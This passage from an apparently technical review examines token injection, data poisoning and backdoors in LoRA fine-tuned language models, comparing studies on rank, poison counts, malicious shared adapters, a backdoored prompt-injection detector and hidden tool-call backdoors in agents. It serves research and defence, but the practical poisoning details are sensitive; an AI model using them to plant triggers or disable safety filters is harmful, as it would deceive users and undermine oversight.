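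The group also used the smallest Arctic model to vary how many dates the software could choose from. They tried one date, 50, 100, 24 historically significant dates and an unlimited number. The shortcut appeared in every case. Mateos Salles infers that the model can learn to react to dates in general as well as to one particular date.

A rough calculation supports him. The group's example code draws from about 73,000 dates between 1900 and 2100. If the software drew evenly from these for 12,500 training reviews, the model would never have seen about 84% of the dates in the test reviews. A model that had memorised individual dates could not have changed nearly all of its answers. Blocking the exact strings found in a dataset would therefore give little protection.

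In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle found a narrower kind of generalisation. Lelle poisoned the training data of a classifier built on Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a language model. After training with a reference to one document in a series of internet standards, the model reacted to references to any document in that series, but not to references with the same structure from other standards bodies. Dates share digits and a format, so the Brown results can't show which of these the model picked up.

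Lelle's study, done outside the Brown group, shows data poisoning working on a LoRA classifier. It uses a different model, task and trigger, so it is not a replication. Lelle also reports that the classifier kept its accuracy on clean inputs, so a trigger can control a model that otherwise performs well.

### Larger models and longer training

Sekhsaria and colleagues tested whether the knowledge of language a large model gains in pretraining helps it resist injected dates. They fine-tuned Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, on IMDB. Half of the positive reviews contained dates equal to 10% of their length. Hardware limits stopped training after 7,500 steps, when the gap was 12.3 points. The group concludes that extensive pretraining did not protect the model.

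The formula for the maximum gap implies that a gap of 12.3 points is possible only if the model misclassified at least 49% of the affected reviews when the dates were absent. A model of that size should do far better on film reviews. It may have learned that a review without dates is probably negative, or it may not have trained long enough to learn the task properly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though more training might fix the second problem.

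The Mistral finding is also a single result without a measure of spread, and it doesn't fit a simple trend with size. Under the same kind of injection, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a gap of less than 1 point, while the 22-million-parameter Arctic model's gap ranged from 7 to 20 points depending on rank. The models also differ in design and training length. The Mistral finding therefore shows that a large model can come to depend on injected dates, but not how vulnerability changes with size.

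The group tested longer training on the smallest Arctic model, again with aggressive injection.

| Training steps | Gap at rank 1 (points) | Gap at rank 64 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 30,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The effect survives 60 times as much training, as the paper stresses, but the gap at rank 1 fell by almost three quarters, with most of the drop in the first 5,000 steps. The paper's main comparison uses the 500-step figures for this model. The paper says that all models were trained until convergence, the point where further training makes little difference, but this is hard to reconcile with a gap that falls by two thirds when training continues. The largest number in the IMDB comparison therefore partly reflects a short training run.

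The smaller gap doesn't establish whether longer training weakened the token's control. A gap of 20.1 points means that the model got at least 81% of the affected reviews wrong without their dates, while a gap of 5.3 points requires an error rate of only 21%. The model may have become better at classifying reviews from their text while every date still determined its prediction. Longer training will probably produce a better classifier, but not necessarily a safer one.

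The user would not notice anything unusual during training either. Mateos Salles plotted the training loss (the error measure that training reduces) for several models trained on injected data, and the curves looked normal.

### Images

In his thesis, Mateos Salles also tried the method on images, where the shortcut was harder to produce. He used CLIP, an OpenAI model with one part that encodes pictures and another that encodes captions, each as a list of numbers. CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar lists for a picture and its own caption and different lists for mismatched pairs.

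He first fine-tuned the image encoder alone as an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. He pasted a different patch onto the pictures for each affected class instead of inserting words. The table shows the accuracy gaps in percentage points across the four LoRA ranks.

| Share of a class's pictures with a patch | One class affected | Five classes affected | All ten classes affected |
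|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.5–1.9 |
| 75% | 0.3–0.4 | 2.6–3.3 | 2.9–4.0 |
| 100% | 9.9–10.0 | 49.9–50.0 | 77.2–89.4 |

The collapse in the last row happens because a model never has to recognise a cat without a patch if every training picture of a cat has one. With one affected class out of ten, the largest possible gap is 10 points, and the model reached it. Mateos Salles also tried a linear probe, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. With all ten classes affected and a patch on every picture, this reduced the gap to 16.7 points.

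He describes the encoder as fairly robust when fewer than 100% of the pictures have patches, but the small gaps don't establish this, because the limit on the gap applies here too. If the model classifies 95% of clean pictures correctly and 75% of the pictures have patches, the gap can be at most about 0.4 points for one affected class and 3.75 points for ten. The reported gaps are close to these limits, so the model may have relied on the patch for nearly every patched picture. Putting the cats' patch on pictures of dogs would test this.

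The results for the full CLIP model are stronger evidence of resistance. Mateos Salles fine-tuned both encoders together with the contrastive loss, and the gap was usually below a tenth of a point, even with a patch on every picture of the affected class. Larger patches and a checkerboard pattern made no difference. The model was also slightly more accurate on clean pictures of the affected class than on patched ones. If the patch had pushed the model towards that class, it should have been more accurate on the patched pictures.

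Mateos Salles hypothesises that a caption such as "an image of a cat" acts as a fixed anchor because it contains no trace of the patch. The loss penalises any change that moves a picture's list of numbers away from its caption's list, including changes caused by the patch. This is plausible but incomplete. An encoder could also learn to move every patched picture towards the right caption, which would reduce the loss and create the shortcut, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why this didn't happen. He notes that limited resources confined him to one CLIP model and one dataset.

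Mateos Salles also tested whether a model could learn the shortcut through in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt and applies it to a new case, without any change to its weights. He used Phi-3.5-vision-instruct, a Microsoft model that writes text and processes pictures with a CLIP encoder. He gave it example pictures with patches and a matching token in each caption, then asked it to classify new pictures with and without patches.

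Accuracy tended to be lower when the new picture had a patch. If the model had learned to connect patches with classes, the patch should have raised accuracy. However, adding patches to the new pictures lowered accuracy by up to six points even when the examples in the prompt were clean, and this loss could hide a weak association. The result is evidence against a strong effect in this one model, and learning from examples in a prompt is quite different from fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset.

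### Models that write text

Sekhsaria and colleagues fine-tuned only classifiers and leave open how injected tokens would affect a model that writes free text. The companion paper, *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, uses the same model families and classification datasets, so it doesn't answer the question either.

Work on backdoors suggests that LoRA can steer generated text too. *LoRATK* (2024) describes backdoored versions of two adapters for Meta's Llama 2, one for writing code and one for solving mathematical problems. One kind of backdoor changed the sentiment of the model's responses, and in the code adapter it reduced the share of positive responses from 73% to 30%. The other kind inserted content that the attacker had chosen, at a rate of 85% in the code adapter and 92.5% in the mathematics adapter.

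The backdoored adapters performed about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the clean code adapter scored 19.8% and the two backdoored versions scored 22% and 19.4%. On a mathematics test, the clean adapter scored 30.2% and the backdoored versions scored 29.3% and 29.9%. A user comparing these scores would have had no reason to reject the backdoored adapters.

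The attacker in *LoRATK* trains the adapter and shares it, so they have more control than someone who publishes only a dataset. The results show that a small LoRA update can hold a backdoor that affects free text, but they don't show that a few label-correlated tokens in someone else's training data would produce one.

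## Does LoRA make the problem worse?

Sekhsaria and colleagues at Brown blame LoRA for at least part of the problem. They write that it "opens the door to short-cut vulnerabilities", and that lower ranks are more vulnerable to aggressive injection. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about backdoors. In their tests, LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, and low ranks resisted them better than high ones. LoRA did worse against untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make the model less accurate overall.

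The dispute covers whether to use LoRA at all and at what rank. Mateos Salles calls the relationship between rank and robustness "non-monotonic", by which he means that a higher rank widens the accuracy gap when injection is light and narrows it when injection is aggressive. This differs from the term's normal meaning, which is that a curve changes direction as the rank rises.

### The projection account

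Mateos Salles explains this pattern with a simplified classifier. A frozen pretrained network turns a text x into a list of d numbers, φ(x). Each label y has its own list of d weights, w_y. For each label, the classifier multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. It then picks the label with the highest score. Fine-tuning adds an update, Δw_y, to each label's weights.

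He assumes that an injected token shifts φ(x) in the same direction whatever the text:

φ(x with token) = φ(x) + αψ

Here ψ is the direction and α is the strength of the injection. He also assumes that ψ has no effect through the pretrained weights, because a date is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews. After fine-tuning, the token therefore changes a label's score by about α⟨Δw_y, ψ⟩, where the brackets again mean multiplying and adding. This change doesn't depend on the review's text, so it is the same for every review, and a large enough change outweighs the review's content.

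The rank enters through the assumption that a rank-r update can use only r directions. To measure how well a direction v fits into them, he uses

a_v(r) = ‖P_r v‖

where P_r projects v onto the available directions. If v has length 1, the result is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no fit at all. The token pushes every affected example the same way, so a single direction captures nearly all of its effect, and a higher rank adds little. Judging a film review takes many directions, so the fit for the task itself keeps improving as the rank rises.

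He argues that under light injection, the shortcut alone brings the training error close to its minimum, and extra rank only strengthens the shortcut. Under aggressive injection, the model learns the tokens so early that they soon stop influencing training. The remaining error comes from examples that the model can classify only by their text, and a higher rank gives it more capacity to learn to do so.

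He says that this is not a formal proof, and he devised it to explain results the group already had. It also has three weaknesses. One is that light and aggressive injection both affected half of the reviews in one class in the main comparison. Under these conditions, a rule that looks only for dates gets at most 75% of a balanced dataset right, whether a marked review contains one date or 14. So the shortcut is no more sufficient under light injection than under aggressive injection.

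The account is also inconsistent, because if one direction captures almost all of the token's effect, a higher rank can do little to sharpen it. Finally, the simplified classifier doesn't need a higher rank. The update to one label's weights is a single list of numbers, and a rank-1 product can equal any such list if training can adjust both of its factors. Rank does constrain real LoRA updates, which change large matrices in many layers, but the simplified classifier leaves these out.

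### The kernel account

Liang and colleagues ask how strongly training responds when someone alters the data. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which gives a number for every pair of examples:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x)ᵀ∇F(x′)

∇F(x) lists how much the model's output on x would change if each trainable parameter were changed slightly on its own. A training step on x′ also changes the model's answer to x if K is large, but if K is zero, training on either example doesn't change the answer to the other.

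If h and h′ are a layer's input vectors for the two examples, that layer contributes hᵀh′ to the kernel under full fine-tuning. Under LoRA it contributes hᵀAᵀAh′, because the matrix A first reduces each vector to r numbers, where r is the rank. With the usual random starting values, AᵀA keeps r directions at about a third of their strength and removes the rest. At rank 8, only 8 directions remain in a layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs. A higher learning rate can make up for the weaker response but cannot restore the missing directions.

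They then use information geometry, the study of how sharply a model's behaviour changes as its parameters change. They prove that two summary measures of this, "information bits" and Rényi entropy, are never larger for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which they describe as LoRA having a smoother geometry.

The proofs cover only the kernel and the two summary measures, so the following inferences about actual attacks are less formal. A backdoor works best when training on triggered examples hardly changes what the model learns from clean ones. With fewer directions available, there are fewer ways to keep the two separate, so a backdoor should be harder for the model to learn. Mislabelled examples do the most damage when they change the same parameters as clean examples, which is more likely when there are few directions.

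The proofs also rest on strong assumptions:

- Every layer is infinitely wide.
- The kernel stays constant during training, so A in effect keeps its random starting directions.
- The network starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuned language models behave similarly enough.
- The starting values of A are small, as they are in standard software.

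The main proof also assumes that only one layer differs between the two methods, but an appendix extends it to all layers.

The two theories disagree largely because of the assumption of a constant kernel, which treats A as fixed at its random starting values. Eight random directions out of 4,096 capture on average only 0.2% of the squared length of any given direction, so a LoRA update confined to them would largely miss the token. In the projection account, by contrast, training finds the token's direction first. Real training adjusts A, and an experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that this matters. Their theory predicts that smaller starting values in A should improve resistance to backdoors and reduce resistance to mislabelled data. Smaller values did improve resistance to backdoors, but they made almost no difference with mislabelled data. Liang and colleagues suggest that the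 constant-kernel assumption fails here because LoRA's weights change during training.

### The gap by rank

The Brown group's evidence that a higher rank helps comes mainly from IMDB. The table shows the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, under aggressive injection into half of one class.

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 22 million parameters | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
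| Arctic, 335 million | 11.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Most of the drop occurs between rank 1 and rank 16, and the group tested no ranks in between. From rank 16 to rank 64, no gap shrinks by more than 1.3 points. The table therefore mostly shows that rank 1 is unusual, and is little help in choosing between ranks 16 and 64.

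The other datasets do not follow the pattern reliably. Between rank 1 and rank 64, the gap shrank in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. On CommonSenseQA, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter OpenELM model rose from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 10.0 at rank 16. Several other models' gaps stayed close to the 10-point maximum at every rank, so they cannot be used to identify a trend. On the biographies, the gap grew with rank for three of the four models.

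Under light injection, the trend depends on the kind of token. These are the gaps for the larger Arctic model on IMDB:

| Injection | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| One HTML tag or pair | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| One date | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Country names, aggressive | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| HTML tags, aggressive | 9.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
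| Dates, aggressive | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The results for country names and HTML tags fit the claim that a higher rank makes light injection more effective, but the results for dates do not. Sekhsaria and colleagues call dates an outlier, which is awkward because they used dates more than any other token. The smallest Arctic model shows the claimed trend with dates, so the exception depends on the model as well as the token.

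Training speed may explain all of these patterns more simply than either theory. The group trained the Arctic models for only 500 steps in these comparisons, and a model with a higher rank may learn more in that time. A rank-1 model may not have time to learn a country name that appears once per review, so its gap is small. Under aggressive injection, every model learns the tokens quickly, but a rank-1 model is slow to learn from the reviews themselves. It makes many mistakes on clean text, so its gap can be large. The larger Arctic model seems to learn dates easily even at rank 1, so a higher rank only reduces its other mistakes.

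The longer training runs support this explanation. Under aggressive injection, the smallest Arctic model's gaps at rank 1 and rank 64 differed by 13.2 points after 500 steps, but by 0.9 after 30,000. If a low rank left the model permanently unable to learn the task, the difference should have persisted. The thesis has no comparable runs for light injection, where this explanation predicts that low-rank models would eventually become as dependent on the token as high-rank ones.

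The token can still steer the model at a high rank, even when the gap is smaller. In the IMDB experiment where a single date determined nearly every prediction, the group used rank 64, the highest it tested.

Mateos Salles also tested DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Switching to DoRA did not fix the problem. With aggressive injection on IMDB, the gap fell from 14.3 points at rank 1 to 6.2 at rank 64 for the smaller Arctic model, and from 6.3 to 3.8 for the larger one. The gaps were somewhat smaller than with LoRA at every rank, but followed the same trend.

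Under light injection, DoRA's results differed between the two models. The smaller model's gap on IMDB rose from 2.2 points at rank 1 to 6.5 at rank 16, then fell to 5.7 at rank 64. The larger model's gap fell steadily from 5.3 to 3.6 points as the rank increased. The claim that a higher rank amplifies light injection therefore did not hold for the larger model on IMDB with DoRA, just as it had not with LoRA and dates.

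### LoRA against full fine-tuning

To blame LoRA for the problem, the group would have to show that full fine-tuning does better on the same data. It fully fine-tuned five models on IMDB with injected tokens, but neither the preprint nor the thesis states how many tokens it injected or what share of the reviews received them. The table compares the gaps with those for LoRA under aggressive injection, but the full fine-tuning runs may have used different injection settings.

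| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, ranks 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 22 million parameters | 4.6 | 7.0–20.1 |
| Arctic, 335 million | 4.3 | 4.0–11.6 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 1.5 | 1.7–18.5 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 14.8 | 1.2–8.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 6.2 | 1.1–1.4 |

If the settings do match, full fine-tuning had a smaller gap than LoRA at every rank for two models and a larger gap at every rank for two others. The result for the larger Arctic model is mixed and could depend on the missing information. Its 4.3-point gap under full fine-tuning would be smaller than LoRA's at rank 1 or rank 16 under aggressive injection, but slightly larger than LoRA's at every rank under light injection with dates.

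If half of one class had tokens, OpenELM's 14.8 points mean that it misclassified at least 59% of the affected reviews without them. As with Mistral Small, either the shortcut or poor training could explain this. Full fine-tuning often needs a lower learning rate than LoRA, and Liang and colleagues used one ten times lower. The Brown group does not report its learning rate for these runs. If it kept its LoRA settings, they may have harmed the larger models.

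Full fine-tuning does not eliminate the problem, since all five models in the comparison had a gap. The comparison does not establish which method is safer.

### Tests with backdoors

Liang and colleagues compared the methods more carefully, but on different attacks. They trained BERT-large, an older Google language model, on six two-label tasks and repeated every run five times. To create a backdoor, they added a fixed trigger to a random share of the training examples and gave them all the same label, regardless of what the text meant. On test inputs with the trigger, LoRA was up to 30% more accurate than full fine-tuning on some tasks, including film-review sentences, and about as accurate on a test of grammatical acceptability. When they flipped random labels instead, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the difference grew as they flipped more.

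They also tried four other backdoor attacks. When the trigger was a writing style, accuracy was 85.5% with LoRA and 75.3% with full fine-tuning. When the trigger was in the instruction, both methods failed almost completely, with accuracies of 53.1% and 51.4%.

The clean-label attack is the closest of these to token injection. Under this attack, models trained with LoRA scored 92.4% and fully fine-tuned models scored 91.8%. Models trained without any poison scored about 93% in a related test, so the attack probably had little effect under either method. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method resists token injection better.

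The argument that LoRA leaves too little room to keep triggered and clean examples apart is weaker for token injection, where the labels are correct. If a triggered example's label has been changed, the label contradicts the text, so the model has to treat the trigger as an exception to what it has otherwise learned. In token injection, the token and the text point to the same label, so triggered and clean examples don't conflict.

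LoRA's advantage was also smaller on a model that writes text. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data for the 3-billion-parameter Llama with three kinds of backdoor, each meant to make the model answer requests it should refuse. The attacks still succeeded 85%, 89% and 85% of the time with LoRA, against 91%, 93% and 87% with full fine-tuning. All six unrounded figures are multiples of 1/99, so the test probably used 99 prompts, which would make the differences six, four and two prompts.

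They tested ranks from 4 to 512 on BERT-large. The model was less resistant to backdoors at higher ranks, and more vulnerable to flipped labels at ranks below a threshold, which was about 16 on the film-review sentences. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tuned these rates so that each method performed well on the task, as a sensible user would, but this makes it hard to attribute the differences to rank alone.

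Lelle changed only the rank, using the Qwen classifier that detects prompt injections. Training on 25 poisoned examples with changed labels, alongside 546 clean ones, gave these results:

| Rank | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 96% |
| 16 | 100% | 96% |
| 32 | 100% | 95% |

The figures for ranks 8 and 32 are averages of three runs, and the rank 8 runs all fell between 52% and 55%. The figure for rank 16 is less certain because it comes from a single run and an extrapolation from sets of three runs with slightly fewer poisoned examples. The three runs with 24 poisoned examples averaged 94%.

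Halving the rank from 16 to 8 weakened the backdoor without making the classifier noticeably worse at its task. This is encouraging for defenders, but the effect was small. At rank 16, the attack success rate passed 53% between 18 and 19 poisoned examples, so halving the rank had roughly the same effect as removing six or seven poisoned examples. The study covered only one small task and no ranks below 8.

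### Which claims about rank survive

The evidence does not support the claim that LoRA allows shortcuts that full fine-tuning would prevent. The Brown group's own fully fine-tuned models also used the injected tokens. In the only comparison with well-documented settings, LoRA was somewhat more resistant than full fine-tuning to backdoors with changed labels. Nobody has yet shown which method is safer against token injection with correct labels.

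The claim that low LoRA ranks are more vulnerable to aggressive injection holds on IMDB, but mainly for rank 1 after short training. The difference in vulnerability probably reflects how well the models had learned to classify reviews rather than how strongly the injected tokens influenced them.

The evidence is better for the opposite claim, that a higher rank makes a faint trigger easier to learn. Lelle's results, the backdoor tests on BERT-large, and the Brown group's country names and HTML tags all support it, across different models and attacks. The effect probably matters most when a model has few poisoned examples or little time to learn from them. It disappears for dates on the larger Arctic model, where even a rank-1 update can learn them.

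A low rank is therefore not a reliable defence. It may weaken some backdoors, but it left Lelle's working about half the time, and it may make the model more sensitive to ordinary labelling errors. A better experiment would train the same model on the same injected data at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, continuing each run until accuracy on clean text stops improving. It would then count the predictions that change when the token is added to texts with other labels.

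## Comparison with backdoors and other data poisoning

Token injection starts with a change to the training data, like other data poisoning, and ends with someone adding chosen text to the model's input, as in prompt injection. The table compares token injection with five better-known attacks. The amounts of data come from published tests and are not minimums.

| Attack | Who acts | What they control | Changes labels? | Data altered | Model on clean inputs | Needed at test time |
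|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token injection (SSTI) | Dataset's creator | Text of examples with one label | No | 25–100% of one class | Normal to poor | The token, or one like it |
| Label-changing backdoor | Anyone who can edit the dataset | Text and labels | Yes | From a few dozen examples | Usually normal | The trigger |
| Clean-label poisoning | Dataset's creator | Content of examples that already have the target label | No | From 1% of the data | Usually normal | The trigger |
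| Untargeted poisoning | Anyone who can edit the dataset | Often only labels | Usually | Varies | Less accurate | Nothing |
| Malicious adapter | Adapter's publisher | Data, training and final weights | Optional | 1–2% of the task data | Usually normal | The trigger |
| Prompt injection | Anyone whose text the model reads | That text | No | None | Unchanged | Hidden instructions |

Researchers also call a label-changing backdoor a dirty-label attack. The attacker takes examples from other classes, adds a trigger and gives them the target label. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, describe a hateful post that the poisoned dataset labels as harmless. Anyone who reads the post can see the error. In a clean-label attack, a post labelled harmless really is harmless, so a reader who checks labels finds nothing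 to correct. *HalluProbe* (2026) notes that tools which look for inconsistent labels also work less well against clean-label poisoning.

Untargeted poisoning is easier to notice than a backdoor because it succeeds only by visibly damaging the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares the two on two datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Flipping labels visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for the digits and fell by at most 3.3 for the clothing. These were simple image classifiers, so the exact figures are a poor guide to language models, but the contrast should still hold. Token injection is an extreme case because the injected token can raise the model's score on the user's own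 test.

Prompt injection does not change the training data. According to *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker may want to replace the model's task or make the model reveal the developer's hidden instructions. An injected date contains no instruction, so a filter that searches inputs for hidden commands would not catch it. The date also has no special effect on a model that never learned to associate dates with a label.

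Token injection is easy to confuse with prompt injection by name, because some prompt injections also involve inserted tokens. Chat models use special markers to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools such as web searches. An attacker can forge these markers inside a tool's result. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) compares a Qwen model fine-tuned on examples of such forgeries with one fine-tuned on injections without markers. Forged markers work because of how the model reads its input, whereas the tokens in SSTI work because of an association the model learned from its training data.

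An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack. The classifier that Lelle poisoned was meant to detect prompt injections, but its backdoor made it classify them as harmless. If a company relied on such a filter, the poisoned training data would remove its protection against prompt injection.

### Where the difference is only one of purpose

Token injection is a clean-label attack by Kirci and Gursoy's definition, because every altered example already had the target label. It is a narrow case, since other clean-label attacks rewrite text in a particular style or sentence structure, or alter images. *CBV* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, assumes an attacker in the same position as SSTI's dataset creator, with no influence over training.

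Mateos Salles says SSTI is not a backdoor attack because he built it for research. If the finished model classifies ordinary text well and gives the target label whenever the token appears, that purpose is the only difference from a backdoor attack, since the model behaves the same way whatever the intent.

Some SSTI models also behave differently from backdoored ones. A backdoor attacker wants the model to work normally on clean text so that users keep it, but an SSTI model may do badly on clean text if every training example of one class contained the token. The result then looks more like untargeted poisoning, except that the model has also learned to use the token as a shortcut for predicting that class.

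The two lines of research also measure success differently. Backdoor studies report the attack success rate:

attack success rate = triggered inputs from other classes that get the target label / all triggered inputs from other classes

The Brown group usually measured its accuracy gap in tests where the token accompanies the correct label, so the gap can't be converted into an attack success rate. The exception is the IMDB experiment that put a date in every test review, where the success rate was at least 96%. That is as high as the rate for many label-changing backdoors, but the group had put dates in all 12,500 training reviews of the chosen class.

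### Malicious adapters

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *LoRATK*, explains why adapters are a convenient way to spread a backdoor. An adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, and people can download several adapters and combine them. *LoRATK* adds that complete models from unknown publishers rarely gain many users, whereas people are more willing to try an unknown adapter because it takes almost no effort.

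Liu and colleagues found that poisoned examples equal to 1% or 2% of an adapter's ordinary training data were enough to plant a backdoor. That is 200 to 400 examples for their code adapter, which had about 20,000 ordinary ones, and only 8 to 16 for their mathematics adapter, which had about 800. The backdoor in the mathematics adapter still worked. On a scale from 0 to 100, an OpenAI model rated the positivity of responses on the chosen subject at 76 with the clean adapter and 32 with the backdoored one.

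They also found that the backdoor and the adapter's ordinary task relied on partly different weights. When they removed the mathematics adapter's updates to the model's feed-forward layers, the success rate of a backdoor that inserted chosen content fell from 92.5% to 35%, while the adapter's score on mathematics problems did not fall. This result comes from one adapter on one base model, but it suggests that some backdoors can be weakened without ruining the adapter.

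An adapter's users usually don't have its training data, so they can't count which tokens accompany which labels. This is also a problem for token injection, because someone could train an adapter on an injected dataset in good faith and then share it. Its users would then get a model with the injected association.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In 2023, Alexander Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction tuning of T5, a Google language model. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat words and phrases of the attacker's choice as negative.

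Researchers had often given the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If a backdoor required a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, larger datasets would be safer because the attacker would have to alter more examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it was wrong for the backdoors they studied.

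Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

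Souly and colleagues then turned to fine-tuning, which is closer to token injection. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still behaved normally without the trigger. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

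For every poisoned example, the dataset in the fine-tuning experiment also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the amount of harmless material varied. The experiment therefore shows that dilution with unrelated clean data doesn't protect the model, but it doesn't test whether adding more examples that bear directly on the poisoned behaviour would.

*SilentCall* (2026) provides further evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, but shows that the number needed can be much larger. It studies backdoors that make an agent (a model that can use software tools) call a tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Near that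 boundary, it depended on the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run, and the training loss did not indicate in advance whether the backdoor would succeed.

Lelle's classifier needed far fewer poisoned examples. With 10, the backdoor worked on 1 of 60 test prompts, the same as in an unpoisoned model. With 15 it worked 31% of the time on average, with 20 it worked 73% of the time, and with 25 it always worked. Those 25 examples were about 4% of the training data, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 95%. Between 18 and 22 examples, runs with the same number of poisoned examples often had quite different results.

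The threshold also depended on the model. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5 examples gave a success rate of 58%, and 15 were enough for full success. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, 25 examples gave rates of about 90% or more in two runs but only 30% in a third. So a defender can't treat 25, or any other number from these experiments, as a safe limit.

| Behaviour | Model | Too few examples | Enough examples |
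|---|---|---|---|
| Treats chosen phrases as negative | T5 | Unknown | 100 |
| Writes gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 | 250 |
| Classes hostile prompts as harmless | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 10 | 25 |
| Classes hostile prompts as harmless | Qwen, 7 billion | 5 (partial success) | 15 |
| Makes hidden tool calls | Qwen, 4 billion | Under 750 | About 1,000, in many runs |
| Gives film reviews the wrong label after SSTI | Not identified | Unknown | 12,500 |

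Sekhsaria and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of injected tokens that would work. On IMDB, the nonzero amounts they tested ranged from 12.5% to 50% of the training set. These amounts are far above those in most backdoor studies, but the experiments don't establish that token injection needs so many.

Clean data can even make poisoned examples more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested this with a trigger meant to make models answer in German. A Qwen model trained only on poisoned examples answered in German at most 4% of the time, even when the number of examples was increased 20-fold. With the dataset size fixed, the rate reached 58.7% for a mixture of poisoned and clean examples, but was zero when all the examples were poisoned. A Gemma model's rate rose from 0% to 98.7% as the amount of clean data increased.

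This result is odd, because a model trained only on German answers should give German answers. The poisoned examples probably carried the behaviour less directly, so the result may not apply to ordinary backdoors. It still complicates the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. It also gives defenders a reason not to test a suspicious batch by training on it alone, since they could miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is mixed with clean data.

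### Why correct labels may require more examples

Kirci and Gursoy explain that clean-label attacks are difficult because the model can learn to predict the labels without the trigger. If a plainly positive review is labeled positive, the model can predict the label from the text and has little need for the trigger, but if a plainly negative review is labeled positive, the trigger is the best available predictor of the label.

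A simplified classifier shows how large the difference could be. Suppose it adds a score for the review's text to a score w for the token, and turns the total s into the probability of the positive label:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Each training step on a positively labelled example containing the token raises w by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the classifier has already learned to judge reviews from their text and gives the correct class a probability of 95%, while w is still zero. Then 1 − p is 0.05 for a correctly labelled positive review and 0.95 for a negative review that an attacker has relabelled as positive, so the relabelled review raises w 19 times as much.

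The difference grows as the classifier starts to use the token. To outweigh a negative text of this strength, w must pass ln 19, or about 2.94. At that value, 1 − p is still 0.5 for the relabelled review but only about 0.003 for the correctly labelled one, so the relabelled example has about 180 times as much influence on w. A real language model doesn't add up separate scores like this, so the figure is only an illustration.

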